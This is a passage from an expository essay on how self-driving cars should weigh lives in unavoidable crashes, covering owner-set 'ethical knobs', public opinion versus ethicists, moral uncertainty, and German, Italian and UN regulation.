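Lotteries also need rules. If the software generates ten paths that hit Ann and one that hits Ben, drawing a path at random gives Ann a 91% chance of being hit. Designers would have to draw between people or groups instead, and decide who belongs in the draw. In the braking example, a coin toss would kill 25 people per 100 emergencies on average, and it would endanger people on the pavement who would have been safe if the car had braked. The case for a lottery is strongest in a tie, with one person on each side at equal risk and both already in the car's path, because choosing at random then causes no additional deaths and favours nobody.

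### Letting the owner choose

The last method, an *owner setting*, lets the car's owner or passenger choose how the car weighs their safety against other people's. Contissa and colleagues call their version an "ethical knob". In its simplest form, it has three positions. In egoistic mode the car always protects its passengers, in altruistic mode it always protects other people, and in impartial mode it gives all lives equal importance.

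Because real cars work with probabilities, Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns continuously. Its position x, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to a passenger's life, and 1 − x is the weight given to another person's. The car multiplies each weight by the chance that the person dies and chooses the manoeuvre with the lower result. In the table, swerving endangers one passenger and continuing endangers one pedestrian. The first three rows use or follow from one of their examples, and the last is their example of an extreme setting.

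| Passenger's weight | If the car swerves | If the car continues | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 50% = 0.25 | 0.5 × 70% = 0.35 | Swerves |
| 0.6 | 0.6 × 50% = 0.30 | 0.4 × 90% = 0.36 | Swerves |
| 0.6 | 0.6 × 50% = 0.30 | 0.4 × 70% = 0.28 | Continues |
| 0.95 | 0.95 × 10% = 0.095 | 0.05 × 100% = 0.05 | Continues |

In the last row, the car kills a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk.

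The knob's main attraction is that it lets people who disagree about morality each follow their own view. Contissa and colleagues also see a legal advantage. Many legal systems recognise a defence of necessity, which can excuse someone who harms another person to escape a serious danger they did not create. A passenger whose life is at stake might have this defence against a criminal charge, though she might still have to pay compensation. A programmer who chose the same manoeuvre for her might not have it, since the programmer was never in danger.

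The knob leaves several decisions to its designers. It has no effect when the passenger is safe and the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, and Contissa and colleagues would have every car minimise deaths in that case. "Impartial" can also mean different things. Suppose continuing gives one pedestrian a 90% chance of dying, while swerving gives each of three passers-by a 60% chance. Continuing causes fewer deaths on average, 0.9 against 1.8. But the philosopher Derek Leben's algorithm, based on John Rawls's theory of justice, would make the car swerve because it minimises the risk to whoever is worst off. Contissa and colleagues reject that result, arguing that someone who didn't know which of the four people they would be should prefer the rule with fewer expected deaths. Designers would also have to choose the knob's starting position, and owners who never changed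 it would be following the company's choice.

A more serious objection is that other people bear much of the risk that an owner chooses. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that free choice would make even the owners worse off. *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on their paper by Pan (2022), presents their example, in which three people are travelling in two cars and are equally likely to be in either. On average, one person dies if every car minimises harm, compared with 1.5 if every car puts its own occupants first.

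We can extend this example to show why an individual would choose the selfish setting. Suppose one car carries one person, the other carries two, and only one car can escape the crash. Each car is equally likely to control the outcome. A car with the moral setting saves the larger group, and a car with the selfish setting saves its own occupants. The table gives the risk of death for one of the three, Johanna, whose setting applies to whichever car she is in.

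| Johanna's risk of death in such a crash | The others choose the moral setting | The others choose the selfish setting |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna chooses the moral setting | 33% | 67% |
| Johanna chooses the selfish setting | 17% | 50% |

If everyone chooses the moral setting, the person travelling alone always dies, and Johanna is that person 33% of the time. If she alone switches to the selfish setting, she dies only when she is travelling alone and the other car is in control, which happens 17% of the time. Switching also lowers her risk when the others are selfish, from 67% to 50%. Everyone has the same reason to choose the selfish setting, but if they all do, each faces a 50% risk instead of 33%. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the government should prescribe one setting for all cars, with the maxim, as Bracanović quotes it, "Minimize the harm for all people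 affected!"

The percentages apply only to people already in such a crash. If these crashes are extremely rare, owners have little reason to care about the setting, and the government can save few lives by prescribing one. The example also includes only people in cars. Pedestrians have no setting of their own, so when owners choose more selfish settings, pedestrians face more danger and get none of the protection.

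A compulsory setting would solve the prisoner's dilemma, but the government would be making the contested decision for everyone, not avoiding it. People who want a car that protects them might then refuse to buy a self-driving one. Sell (2023) defends a compulsory utilitarian setting in the master's thesis *Ethical decision-making in autonomous vehicles*, but concedes that none of its arguments necessarily proves that this setting is the best.

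Lawmakers could instead let owners choose within limits, much as the collective consent model leaves the final choice among permitted options to a later stage. Contissa and colleagues think regulation or case law should determine how selfish a setting may be, and insurers should charge more for settings that endanger others. Setting the limit would itself be a decision about whose safety counts for more. Capping the knob at 0.6 would allow a passenger's life to count for one and a half times as much as a pedestrian's, while capping it at 0.5 would forbid owners to favour themselves at all.

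## Should public opinion count for more or less where ethicists disagree?

A lawmaker who has to cap the owner setting at 0.5 or 0.6 could look at a poll or ask moral philosophers. The public and the philosophers may each be divided, but not always on the same questions. The table gives an example of each combination of agreement and disagreement.

| | Ethicists largely agree | Ethicists disagree |
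|---|---|---|
| **The public largely agrees** | Should a car consider people's sex when it can't avoid hitting someone? | Should a car steer into one person to save five? |
| **The public is divided** | Should a passenger who is late for a meeting be able to pay to switch off some safety features? | Should a car favour people crossing legally over people crossing on red? |

Nearly everyone in Bigman and Gray's surveys wanted cars to ignore sex, and the main moral theories agree. It is harder to settle whether a car may steer into one person to save several. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, cites a study in which about 90% of people thought it permissible to turn a runaway tram away from five people and towards one. Philosophers still disagree, and Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose 1985 paper made the case famous, later gave up the view that turning the tram is permissible.

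The public and ethicists are both divided over whether a self-driving car should favour people who cross legally over those who cross on red. Only 53.1% of Bigman and Gray's second sample wanted this. Savulescu and colleagues expect moral theories to give different answers. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, care only about the consequences of favouring careful people, while contractualists, who look for rules that people could agree to, can also consider what each person deserves.

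The late passenger is Himmelreich's example. Most moral theories would probably reject the payment, because it endangers strangers to save one person a few minutes. The divided public in that cell is an assumption.

A poll can show whether a decision is contested, because that is a fact about people's opinions. A *reasonable disagreement* remains among informed, impartial people who have heard the arguments. Ethicists are a rough stand-in for such people because they have heard the arguments. A town might be divided over the late passenger only because half its residents don't know what the safety features do. Another town might agree that the car should steer into one person, then divide after its residents hear Foot's example of the surgeon.

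### From survey answers to a policy

Savulescu and colleagues propose a procedure for using public opinion without simply obeying it, which they call Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice. It has four steps:

1. Screen the survey data for bias.
2. Compare the attitudes that remain with several moral theories and principles.
3. Deliberate, first among citizens where possible and then among policymakers.
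4. Pass the resulting policy to the democratic process.

Collective reflective equilibrium takes its name from a method that John Rawls outlined in 1951. In the usual version, one person compares their judgments about particular cases with general principles and revises both until they fit together. The collective version starts from the public's judgments. It does not revise the ethical theories, because it aims to find a defensible policy rather than settle which theory is true.

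Screening removes answers that depend on irrelevant things, such as the order of the questions or the respondent's mood. Respondents must also understand the question and have time to think, and the sample should reflect the whole population. Savulescu and colleagues would also check what people say against what they do. In surveys, fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. Small studies of behaviour, for example in virtual reality, could help correct large surveys. Awad and colleagues would presumably object to using such studies for car crashes, since they think a driver's behaviour in an emergency is irrelevant to what people want on reflection.

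Savulescu and colleagues argue that the Moral Machine data pass the screening reasonably well. They rely on two checks by Awad and colleagues. One compared visitors of different backgrounds, and the other compared visitors who read the written descriptions with those who didn't. Neither check could detect the effect of leaving out an option to treat everyone equally. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, argues that screening should cover such design choices. He would also ask whether a car could act on the answers, since current systems can't reliably detect age, sex or social status.

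For the second step, policymakers need a list of ethical theories. Using the theories that citizens hold would make the policy more legitimate, while using those that philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism would make it easier to justify. Savulescu and colleagues favour the philosophers' list but want some balance between the two. A public attitude gains support from each theory it fits, partly because policymakers can then justify a policy based on it to more people. If most reasonable theories reject an attitude, policymakers should dismiss it, however popular it is.

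Citizens' juries can then clarify what people meant by their answers and where their values conflict. Next, policymakers, advised by specialists and the people most affected, are supposed to reconcile the public's judgments with the public's principles. They are also supposed to set aside their own intuitions, although this would be hard to check. Elected bodies have the final say. Once the cars are on the road, auditors should collect the cars' decisions and check whether they make ethical sense.

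The paper's central claim is that public attitudes should count for much more where disagreement is reasonable than where ethicists agree. If every serious theory rejects a preference, its popularity is a poor reason to adopt it. If the theories conflict, several policies may be defensible, and public support is a reason to choose one of them.

Giving public opinion more weight where ethicists disagree helps decide whether a car should steer into one person to save five, because the public has a clear view. It helps much less in deciding how a car should treat people who cross on red, because the public is closely divided. Doubling the weight of a poll that splits 53 to 47 adds almost as much to one side as to the other. So where ethicists and the public are both divided, public opinion may deserve more weight but still give lawmakers little guidance.

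### Numbers, age, sex and disability

Savulescu and colleagues test their procedure on four preferences and three theories. Under their Kantian theory, human dignity forbids sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others. The contractualist theory is based on what people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which of those involved they would be.

| | Public preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | The paper's conclusion |
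|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Save more people | Toss a coin, on a strict reading | Save more people | Save more people | The preference has a strong claim to shape policy |
| Sex | Save women | Ignore sex | Ignore sex | Ignore sex | Reject the preference |
| Age | Save the young | Ignore age | Save the young | Probably save the young if the gap is large | Needs further study; perhaps count only large differences |
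| Disability | Save people without disabilities | Ignore disability | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps count only very severe disability | Inconclusive; needs better data |

The conclusion that cars should treat men and women equally is the most secure. Someone behind the veil of ignorance would not know their own sex, so they would want men and women to have an equal chance. This conclusion also conflicts little with public opinion, since few people want cars to favour women when they can choose equal treatment instead.

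Much of the evidence on the other features comes from a study about intensive care, in which people chose which infants to save when resources were scarce. Of 109 participants, 107 would save five lives rather than one, and two would toss a coin. Participants favoured the infant who would live longer when the difference was large, but tended to toss a coin when one would live to 40 and the other to 41. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that age might be treated similarly, so that a ten-year-old would have priority over an 80-year-old but perhaps not over a 20-year-old.

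Participants also favoured infants without disabilities in every case, even when the disability was mild. Many disabled people report high satisfaction with their lives, and most people, including doctors, are poor at predicting how they would feel if they became disabled. The preference may therefore be a prejudice that screening should remove. Savulescu and colleagues accept that profound impairments, such as permanent unconsciousness, could count. That exception may matter in a hospital, where doctors have records and time to read them, but a car has neither, and the pedestrians it encounters would not be permanently unconscious.

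The results for numbers and age raise a problem for the method. Two of the three theories broadly support the public's preference in both cases, so the count alone can't explain why the paper treats numbers as almost settled and age as open. Part of the explanation is that contractualism gives only qualified support on age, but the paper also objects that the Kantian coin toss is "wildly inconsistent with robust global public preferences". It thus uses public opinion to help discredit one of the theories that were supposed to test public opinion.

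The score also depends on which theories, and which versions of them, are included. A German government commission read the Kantian principle as forbidding a car to change course and sacrifice someone uninvolved. That reading would allow the car to brake without a coin toss. Nyholm (2018) includes virtue ethics in an overview of the same debate, and adding it as a fourth theory could turn a two-to-one majority into a tie.

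Even the public's view on saving more lives is disputed. Hölzer says that Paulo and Kirchmair, in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), report that 81.6% of people in one of Bigman and Gray's studies still wanted to save more lives when they could choose equal treatment, and only 17.9% chose equality. He believes they may have reversed the two figures. A reversal would be surprising, because equal treatment was not the most common answer about how many to save in Bigman and Gray's first study, and the second study made it sound harsher. The intensive-care result also suggests that people favor saving more lives. Still, Hölzer is right that it matters which figure is correct, because a reversal would remove some of the best evidence of public agreement.

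### When theories support both sides

Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no "ready recipe" for handling a widespread intuition that some ethical theories support and others reject. They write that a policy based on such an intuition may be legitimate but would have only qualified moral justification. This is a serious gap, because they want public opinion to count for more in these cases.

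They do suggest giving more weight to theories that better reflect the public's views, but this counts public opinion twice. Suppose that 80% of people want cars to favour children and 20% want them to ignore age, and that one moral theory supports each side. If each theory's weight matches its public support, the theory that favours children gets 80% of the weight. The majority view then passes the philosophical test because it is the majority view. The test could still reject a preference that no theory supports, but it could not overturn a popular one when the theories disagree.

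Paulo and Kirchmair propose human rights as a tie-breaker because these express values that countries have already agreed on after long negotiation. Hölzer describes how they apply this to age. The Moral Machine's visitors favoured the young, but 61.1% of people in one of Bigman and Gray's studies preferred equal treatment, and moral theories disagree. Since human rights include protection against discrimination, and most jurisdictions ban discrimination by age, the tie-breaker favours ignoring age.

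Hölzer doubts that this adds an independent moral reason, because the right to equality may only repeat what is already in Kantian theory. He also points out that the tie-breaker can exclude some policies without choosing among those that remain. It would not settle where the car should drive between the lorry and the cyclist, because neither the middle of the gap nor a position 30 cm nearer the lorry discriminates by age or sex. Both sides could also appeal to a right to physical safety, one for the cyclist and the other for the people in the car.

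### Rules that everyone could accept

In *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, Brändle and Schmidt (2021) assume that ethical disagreement will last. Following Rawls's later work, they expect people in a free society to hold different religions, philosophies and world views, many of which are reasonable but incompatible. A traffic rule based on only one of them, such as utilitarianism, gives everyone else too little reason to accept it. *Public reason* therefore requires lawmakers to justify important rules with premises that all reasonable citizens share. Rawls called this shared ground an overlapping consensus.

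Researchers would first find out which commitments people share, partly through surveys, and then collect those relevant to the problem. One might be a right to mobility, and another the belief that nobody may impose a serious health risk on others. These conflict on the road, so deliberators would adjust them in different ways and choose the system that is most plausible as a whole. They could revise any of the commitments. A driving rule is justified if it belongs to the system they choose.

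Himmelreich wanted a political compromise between people's values, and Keeling replied that a society could accept an immoral rule. Brändle and Schmidt seek a middle position by justifying rules morally from the start, but only with moral premises that citizens share. They add that a compromise between opposing camps tends to last only until one camp becomes stronger, while people who see a rule as following from their own convictions have a more lasting reason to obey it.

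Under this approach, majority support for a rule is not enough to justify it, but surveys can help identify shared premises. A town could be evenly divided over the 30 cm and still agree on much of what matters. Brändle and Schmidt discuss a similar choice, in which a car gives a cyclist more room but becomes more likely to hit an object. They offer two reasons for doing this: the cyclist would probably suffer worse injuries, and the person in the car creates more of the danger by bringing speed and mass to the road. Even people who want the car to stay in the middle might accept both reasons.

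The distance would still be unsettled, because two residents could accept both reasons and disagree about whether they justify injuring one more occupant for every cyclist spared. Brändle and Schmidt acknowledge that citizens may weigh a shared commitment differently. Much also depends on who counts as reasonable. Someone who wants cars to protect rich people first is presumably not reasonable, but excluding that view requires a moral judgment before the search for shared premises begins.

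If people share too few premises, Brändle and Schmidt suggest holding self-driving cars to roughly the same rules as human drivers as a stopgap. They are not very satisfied with this, because traffic law relies on human abilities such as "anticipatory driving", which are hard to translate into code, and because a machine might be able to follow better rules than any human could. They also consider whether a society should refuse to allow the cars at all, for instance if it can't agree on how well a responsible human drives and so has no standard for licensing a machine.

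### Weighing theories by probability

When ethicists disagree, a designer can also treat moral theories as uncertain hypotheses. The designer gives each theory a *credence*, the probability that it is correct, and chooses the option with the best average result across the theories, weighted by credence. The calculation is the same as for expected utility, but the uncertainty is about morality instead of the crash.

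Suppose a car can either brake and kill two people in its lane or swerve and kill one person on the pavement. Suppose also that its designer has 70% credence in a theory that measures badness by the number of deaths, and 30% in a theory that forbids steering into an uninvolved person. Under the first theory, braking has a badness of 2 and swerving has a badness of 1. Under the second, braking has a badness of 0 and swerving has a badness of k.

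expected badness of braking = (0.7 × 2) + (0.3 × 0) = 1.4

expected badness of swerving = (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × k) = 0.7 + 0.3k

The car should swerve if k is less than about 2.3.

| Badness of steering into the bystander (k) | Expected badness of swerving | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | Swerve |
| 2 | 1.3 | Swerve |
| 5 | 2.2 | Brake |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Brake |

To set k, the designer has to decide how many deaths on one theory's scale are as bad as a forbidden act on the other's, but neither theory provides a way to convert between the two scales. If the prohibition is absolute, k has no upper limit, and the car must brake even if the designer thinks the theory containing the prohibition has only a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Averaging different people's weights in the voting prototype raised a similar difficulty.

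One remedy is to rescale each theory so that its better option scores 0 and its worse option 1. The expected badness is then 0.7 for braking and 0.3 for swerving, so the car swerves. But with two options, this method always follows the theory with the higher credence, which amounts to majority rule among theories. It also ignores the size of the stakes, since the scores would be the same if braking killed a hundred people.

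Savulescu and colleagues briefly mention moral uncertainty as a further, more controversial reason to prefer policies that fit most theories. Moral uncertainty can also support their central claim if people's judgments are some evidence of what is right. With k = 5, the car should swerve only if the designer's credence in counting deaths is above five-sixths, or about 83%. A good survey could therefore change the decision if that credence is 80%, but almost certainly not if it is 99%.

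This version of the claim has two limits. First, public opinion matters most when credences are close to the threshold, which may not be where ethicists are evenly split. A designer at 50% would need evidence strong enough to move them to 83%. Second, a closely divided public provides almost equal evidence for both sides, so it would hardly change anyone's credence.

### Leaving the decision to politics

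Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez argue in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?* that lawmakers should treat the regulation of self-driving cars as a political question instead of looking for the right moral theory. A driver in an emergency can ask the moral question of what she owes to other people, but a parliament that regulates every car has to ask what we should do, given our ends and the means we have. A good answer serves the community's general ends, such as safety and freedom.

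Under this approach, people's moral views still matter, but as facts about the society that a lawmaker needs to know to write a workable rule, much as she needs to know how people drive. Neither these views nor the advice of philosophers determines whether the rule is good. Ladd (2021), in *Voitures autonomes, dilemmes moraux et éclipse du politique*, also criticises the usual focus on dilemmas, and argues that Foot's tram case is not strictly a moral dilemma and that Foot never intended it as one.

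Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues give the example of a car whose brakes fail as it approaches a group of pedestrians. A community that wants to save as many lives as possible in traffic might conclude that protecting pedestrians is usually the best way to do so, because they are more vulnerable. Parliament could then require every car to give pedestrians priority. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues think this would not favour one part of society over another, since anyone can walk one day and travel by car the next. They want all the cars in a territory to follow the same rules, and oppose letting companies or buyers choose the priorities.

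Deciding by the community's ends is attractive when opinion is closely divided, because a parliament can reach a decision without first resolving the moral argument. But the community's ends may be just as contested. In the lorry example, three people suffer serious injuries wherever the car drives, so the aim of reducing injuries doesn't determine where it should drive. A rule to protect the more vulnerable side would move the car, but passengers who never cycle could object that they would bear the extra risk without benefiting. The argument that everyone takes a turn in each role is weaker for cyclists than for pedestrians, since some people never cycle. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues treat the ranking of ends as mainly an empirical matter, yet a town that is divided over moving the car 30 cm may also be divided over how to rank safety against mobility.

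They accept that a community could rank individual freedom far above safety. Critics might call this immoral, but lawmakers would still have to serve the community's goals. If those goals included keeping traffic fast even if cyclists died as a result, lawmakers would have no moral reason under this approach to refuse. Brändle and Schmidt suspect that the approach can't properly distinguish legitimate from illegitimate authority, but they leave the full argument for later work. Constitutional rights could protect cyclists, but lawmakers would then be treating some moral limits as more than facts about public opinion.

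### Testing whether deliberation changes minds

Supporters of these approaches often want citizens to deliberate. Savulescu and colleagues recommend citizens' juries, and Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues recommend consensus conferences, in which a panel of citizens questions experts and looks for an informed agreement. The conferences would ask participants to think about the public good and their community's values as well as their own. Neither paper reports a trial on self-driving cars, so both leave open how far deliberation would reduce disagreement.

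A useful trial would record each participant's opinion privately before and after the discussion. It would also survey similar people who did not take part, because a crash in the news could change everyone's views in the meantime. Organisers would need several panels, since one persuasive speaker can sway a whole panel.

Suppose a town held ten such panels on the 30 cm, each evenly divided at the start. If all ten ended with about 80% in favour of moving the car, the original split probably reflected missing information or arguments people had not heard. If five moved strongly towards one side and five towards the other, the result would probably depend on who happened to be on each panel. If all ten heard the same good evidence and remained evenly divided, the contested decision would also be one on which people reasonably disagree, and somebody with the authority would still have to set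 the distance.

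## What have governments and companies decided?

A parliament has the authority to make these decisions, and in 2021 Germany's passed a law on self-driving cars that includes rules for cases where harm is unavoidable. The law gives human life the highest priority and prohibits weighing lives by personal characteristics such as age, but it does not specify how far a car should stay from a cyclist. Its rules draw on a report by an expert commission, which went further than parliament on some questions and could not agree on others.

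### Germany's Ethics Commission

The German transport minister appointed an ethics commission, which first met in September 2016 and reported nine months later. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 non-binding ethical rules. A former constitutional judge chaired the 14-member commission, which included philosophers, lawyers and engineers, a Catholic bishop, the heads of a motoring club and a consumer federation, and executives from Volkswagen and from Daimler, which made Mercedes-Benz cars. The full commission met five times, and members questioned nine outside experts and rode in test vehicles. The report's account of its procedure mentions no public survey and no voting rule for the members. The Moral Machine website was already open, but its results did not appear until 2018.

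Like many engineers, the Commission wanted cars to avoid dilemmas. In Rule 5, it suggested limiting the cars to places they can handle, improving their sensors and brakes, warning people at risk, and building roads that help prevent danger. It also said that cars should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. But the Commission did not think these measures would prevent every accident, so it added rules for the rest.

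Rule 7 requires a car to damage property or hit an animal if this prevents injury to a person. The members recognised that damaging property could cause wider harm, such as an oil spill if a car hits a road tanker, or the loss of a city's electricity. They adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it offered the greatest potential to reduce accidents in most cases.

Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interviewer asks Christoph Lütge, a member of the Commission and a professor at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), whether a car that had to hit either a child or an older person should hit the child or the older person. TUM published the interview under the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". Rule 9 comes close to this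 principle by excluding these traits as a basis for the decision, but in the interviewer's example the car will still hit somebody, and its program will affect whom it hits.

The Commission's deeper worry was that programmers would make moral choices for drivers, even if those choices were morally correct. In its example, a car on a hillside road comes upon several children playing. A human driver could choose to give up his own life by driving over the cliff rather than risk hitting them. If a programmer makes the car drive over the cliff, someone else has made that choice for him.

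The Commission's rules do not settle the example. They say that nobody may require car users to sacrifice themselves for others, and that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. If the children count as uninvolved, these rules conflict, because the car can't protect both the driver and the children.

### One life against several

The Commission found it even harder to decide whether a car may hit one person to avoid hitting several. Rule 9 forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The Commission reconciles these apparently conflicting statements by distinguishing a decision about known victims from a program written before anyone knows who the victims will be.

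For known victims, the Commission follows a 2006 judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on the Aviation Security Act, which had allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims, because this would treat those sacrificed as mere instruments.

The Commission compares programming cars in advance to minimise injuries with compulsory vaccination. A vaccine may harm a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and everyone's risk of infection falls. Vaccination is therefore in the interests of everyone beforehand, including the people it later harms. The Commission thinks the same argument could justify such a program, provided it "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure".

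That condition is very demanding. In an invented version of the lorry example, a car in the middle of the gap seriously injures four cyclists and one occupant per million passes. If it moves 30 cm towards the lorry, it injures one cyclist and two occupants. Let c be the share of these encounters in which a particular person is the cyclist and not the occupant. That person's risk, in serious injuries per million encounters, is

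middle of the gap: 4c + (1 − c) = 1 + 3c

30 cm nearer the lorry: c + 2(1 − c) = 2 − c

| Share of encounters as the cyclist (stipulated) | Middle of the gap | 30 cm nearer the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 2 |
| 25% | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 4 | 1 |

Moving the car reduces total injuries from five to three, but it raises the risk for everyone who cycles in less than a quarter of the encounters. The vaccination argument would fully apply only if everyone cycled equally often.

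The condition is easier to meet if we compare the program with human drivers. Suppose human drivers would injure eight cyclists and four occupants per million passes. Cyclists and occupants would then both be safer with a self-driving car in either position, though not "in equal measure". Neither position meets the condition if the benefits must be strictly equal. If everyone only has to benefit, both positions meet it, and somebody still has to choose between them. The Commission does not explain which comparison it means.

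It also refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and regards any killing by an autonomous vehicle as a wrong. It would presumably forbid a car from swerving onto the pavement and killing 10 people to spare 40 in the lane, because the 10 were not involved.

The Commission's members could not agree about cases in which everyone is already in danger, such as when a car is sliding towards three people and can steer only enough to hit one of them instead. The report says it would seem reasonable to demand the fewest deaths, but recommends further study.

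### What the Road Traffic Act requires

Germany's federal government responded two months later with an action plan (Bundesregierung, 2017). It promised a binding legal framework with three principles for unavoidable accidents. Cars should avoid such situations as far as possible, always protect people before property, and never classify people by personal characteristics. The government mentioned the ban on offsetting victims in its summary of the Commission's report, but did not include it among these principles. Instead, it promised more research on dilemmas.

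Parliament turned the principles into binding law in section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. The justice ministry publishes the current text, including amendments up to May 2026, as the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909). It requires every car that drives without a human driver to have an accident-avoidance system that

- aims to avoid and reduce damage;
- considers the importance of different legally protected interests when it can't avoid harming one or another, and gives the highest priority to human life;
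- gives no further weight to personal characteristics when it can't avoid endangering one human life or another.

The German government explained this wording in its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). It named age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples of personal characteristics. The law does not list dilemmas with an answer for each because the government thought any such list would be incomplete and a general rule would give programmers a better framework.

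The table compares the Commission's advice with the law.

| Question | Ethics Commission (advice) | Road Traffic Act (binding) |
|---|---|---|
| May a car protect property at a person's expense? | No | Human life has the highest priority |
| May it consider age or sex? | No distinction by personal features | No weighting by personal characteristics when lives are at stake |
| May it hit one person to save several? | No offsetting of victims; no consensus if all are already in danger | The accident-avoidance clause does not mention numbers |
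| May it sacrifice someone uninvolved? | No | The accident-avoidance clause does not mention this |
| Must passengers sacrifice themselves? | No | The accident-avoidance clause does not rank passengers and others |

The Act therefore excludes some reasons but leaves the most disputed trade-off open. The number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic, so the third requirement does not stop a car from counting them. A carmaker could argue that fewer deaths mean less damage, which is the system's aim under the first requirement. A victim's family could reply that the constitution protects human dignity and the right to life, and that under the bill programmers must respect both and take account of the Commission's work. Both arguments are reasonable, and a court may have to choose between them.

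The ban on using personal characteristics is clearer, but not completely clear. A car may presumably recognise a child to predict that she could run into the road, because this does not give her life more or less weight. It is less certain whether software may use age to estimate how likely a collision is to be fatal. In the earlier example, software that did this always hit the young adult to reduce expected deaths. Its designers had assigned no value to age, but the young adult could reasonably say that the result weighted lives by age.

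"Highest priority" is ambiguous too. A manoeuvre might slightly lower the chance that a cyclist dies but make a passenger much more likely to break an arm, and the clause doesn't specify how to weigh the two risks. If any reduction in the risk of death came first, however small, the car would have to accept almost unlimited minor injuries. Few people would want that, but a carmaker that rejects this reading has to decide for itself how much risk of injury to accept for a given reduction in the risk of death.

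None of this determines whether a car should move 30 cm towards the lorry. The Act requires self-driving cars to obey the traffic rules for human drivers, so any minimum distance for passing a cyclist applies to them too. If both positions meet the minimum, the car has to trade off serious injuries to cyclists against serious injuries to occupants, and the law does not rank one above the other.

### Does German law follow the public?

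"The Moral Machine experiment", in a passage quoted by Savulescu and colleagues, suggests that visitors' three strongest preferences could serve as "building blocks" for discussing a universal machine ethics, even if policymakers did not endorse them in the end. Those preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. German law adopts the first, rejects the third and leaves the second open.

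Most British and American respondents chose equal treatment when a survey offered that option, so rejecting age as a criterion conflicts with public opinion less than it appears to. But lawmakers do not seem to have relied on such surveys. The bill's explanation of the clause on dilemmas cites the constitution and the Commission but no polls.

Lawmakers passed the law under a formal voting rule, although nobody voted on individual dilemmas. The Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, adopted it with the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states. Savulescu and colleagues would consider this enough public involvement, because they argue that a law without public support can still be legitimate in a democracy if citizens took part in making it, for example by electing the lawmakers. The constitution also limits what a majority can do. Even if most Germans wanted cars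 to spare the young, a law requiring this would have to satisfy the same guarantees of dignity and life.

In its 2017 action plan, the government also promised a dialogue with society. It said the dialogue was meant to build broad acceptance and help all groups in the population take part in mobility, and it wrote mostly about explaining the technology and its safety rules. The Commission had similarly written that the public is entitled to information about new technologies. People can object in such a dialogue, and officials may listen, but this differs from asking the public to help choose the rules.

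### Where the car may go and who can overrule it

Much of the German law concerns ordinary driving, where it can prevent more harm than any rule for dilemmas. A car without a driver may operate only in areas the authorities have approved. The bill gives railway crossings without barriers as an example of a place that might not qualify. If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must enter a "minimal-risk condition", which means stopping at the safest available place with its hazard lights on.

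The government's bill defined this condition in terms of stopping to provide the greatest possible safety for other road users and third parties. The current text adds the car's occupants and lists them first. Nothing suggests that the order is a ranking, but the change at least means that a place may not count as safe if stopping there endangers the car's own passengers.

Under German law, a person called the technical supervisor can approve a manoeuvre from a distance or switch the system off. But the car must check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders, and if it would endanger people in traffic or bystanders, the car must stop instead of carrying it out.

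This rule would probably have mattered if the attack on the occupied Waymo car in San Francisco had happened in Germany. A remote operator might have wanted the car to edge past the attacker, but the rule would apparently have forbidden this if it put him at risk, even though he had created the danger. The current text also lets occupants switch the system off, but that would only have put the car into its minimal-risk condition, and these passengers needed it to drive away. Parliament may not have had such an attack in mind, but the clause makes no exception for someone who threatens the passengers.

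Italy is considering a different division of responsibility. Giornale di Brescia's *Se il volante passa all’intelligenza artificiale chi decide cosa è giusto?* reports that the Italian government approved a draft reform of the Highway Code on 13 October 2026. The draft, which is not yet law, would define automated and fully automated vehicles for the first time. It would also create a "controller", who must step in during emergencies and is responsible for the vehicle even while it drives itself.

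The newspaper's columnist Marco Tedoldi objects that naming someone to answer for a crash does not settle who may decide beforehand which principles the car follows. He wants a democratic decision about which choices to leave to algorithms. If the final law keeps the controller's role, that person could also be responsible for a manoeuvre that someone else programmed and that happened too fast to prevent.

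### Driving as well as a competent human

On 24 June 2026, a vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The forum passed a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation, according to FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international motoring federation. Both take effect through the countries that apply them. They were expected to enter into force in late July, according to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

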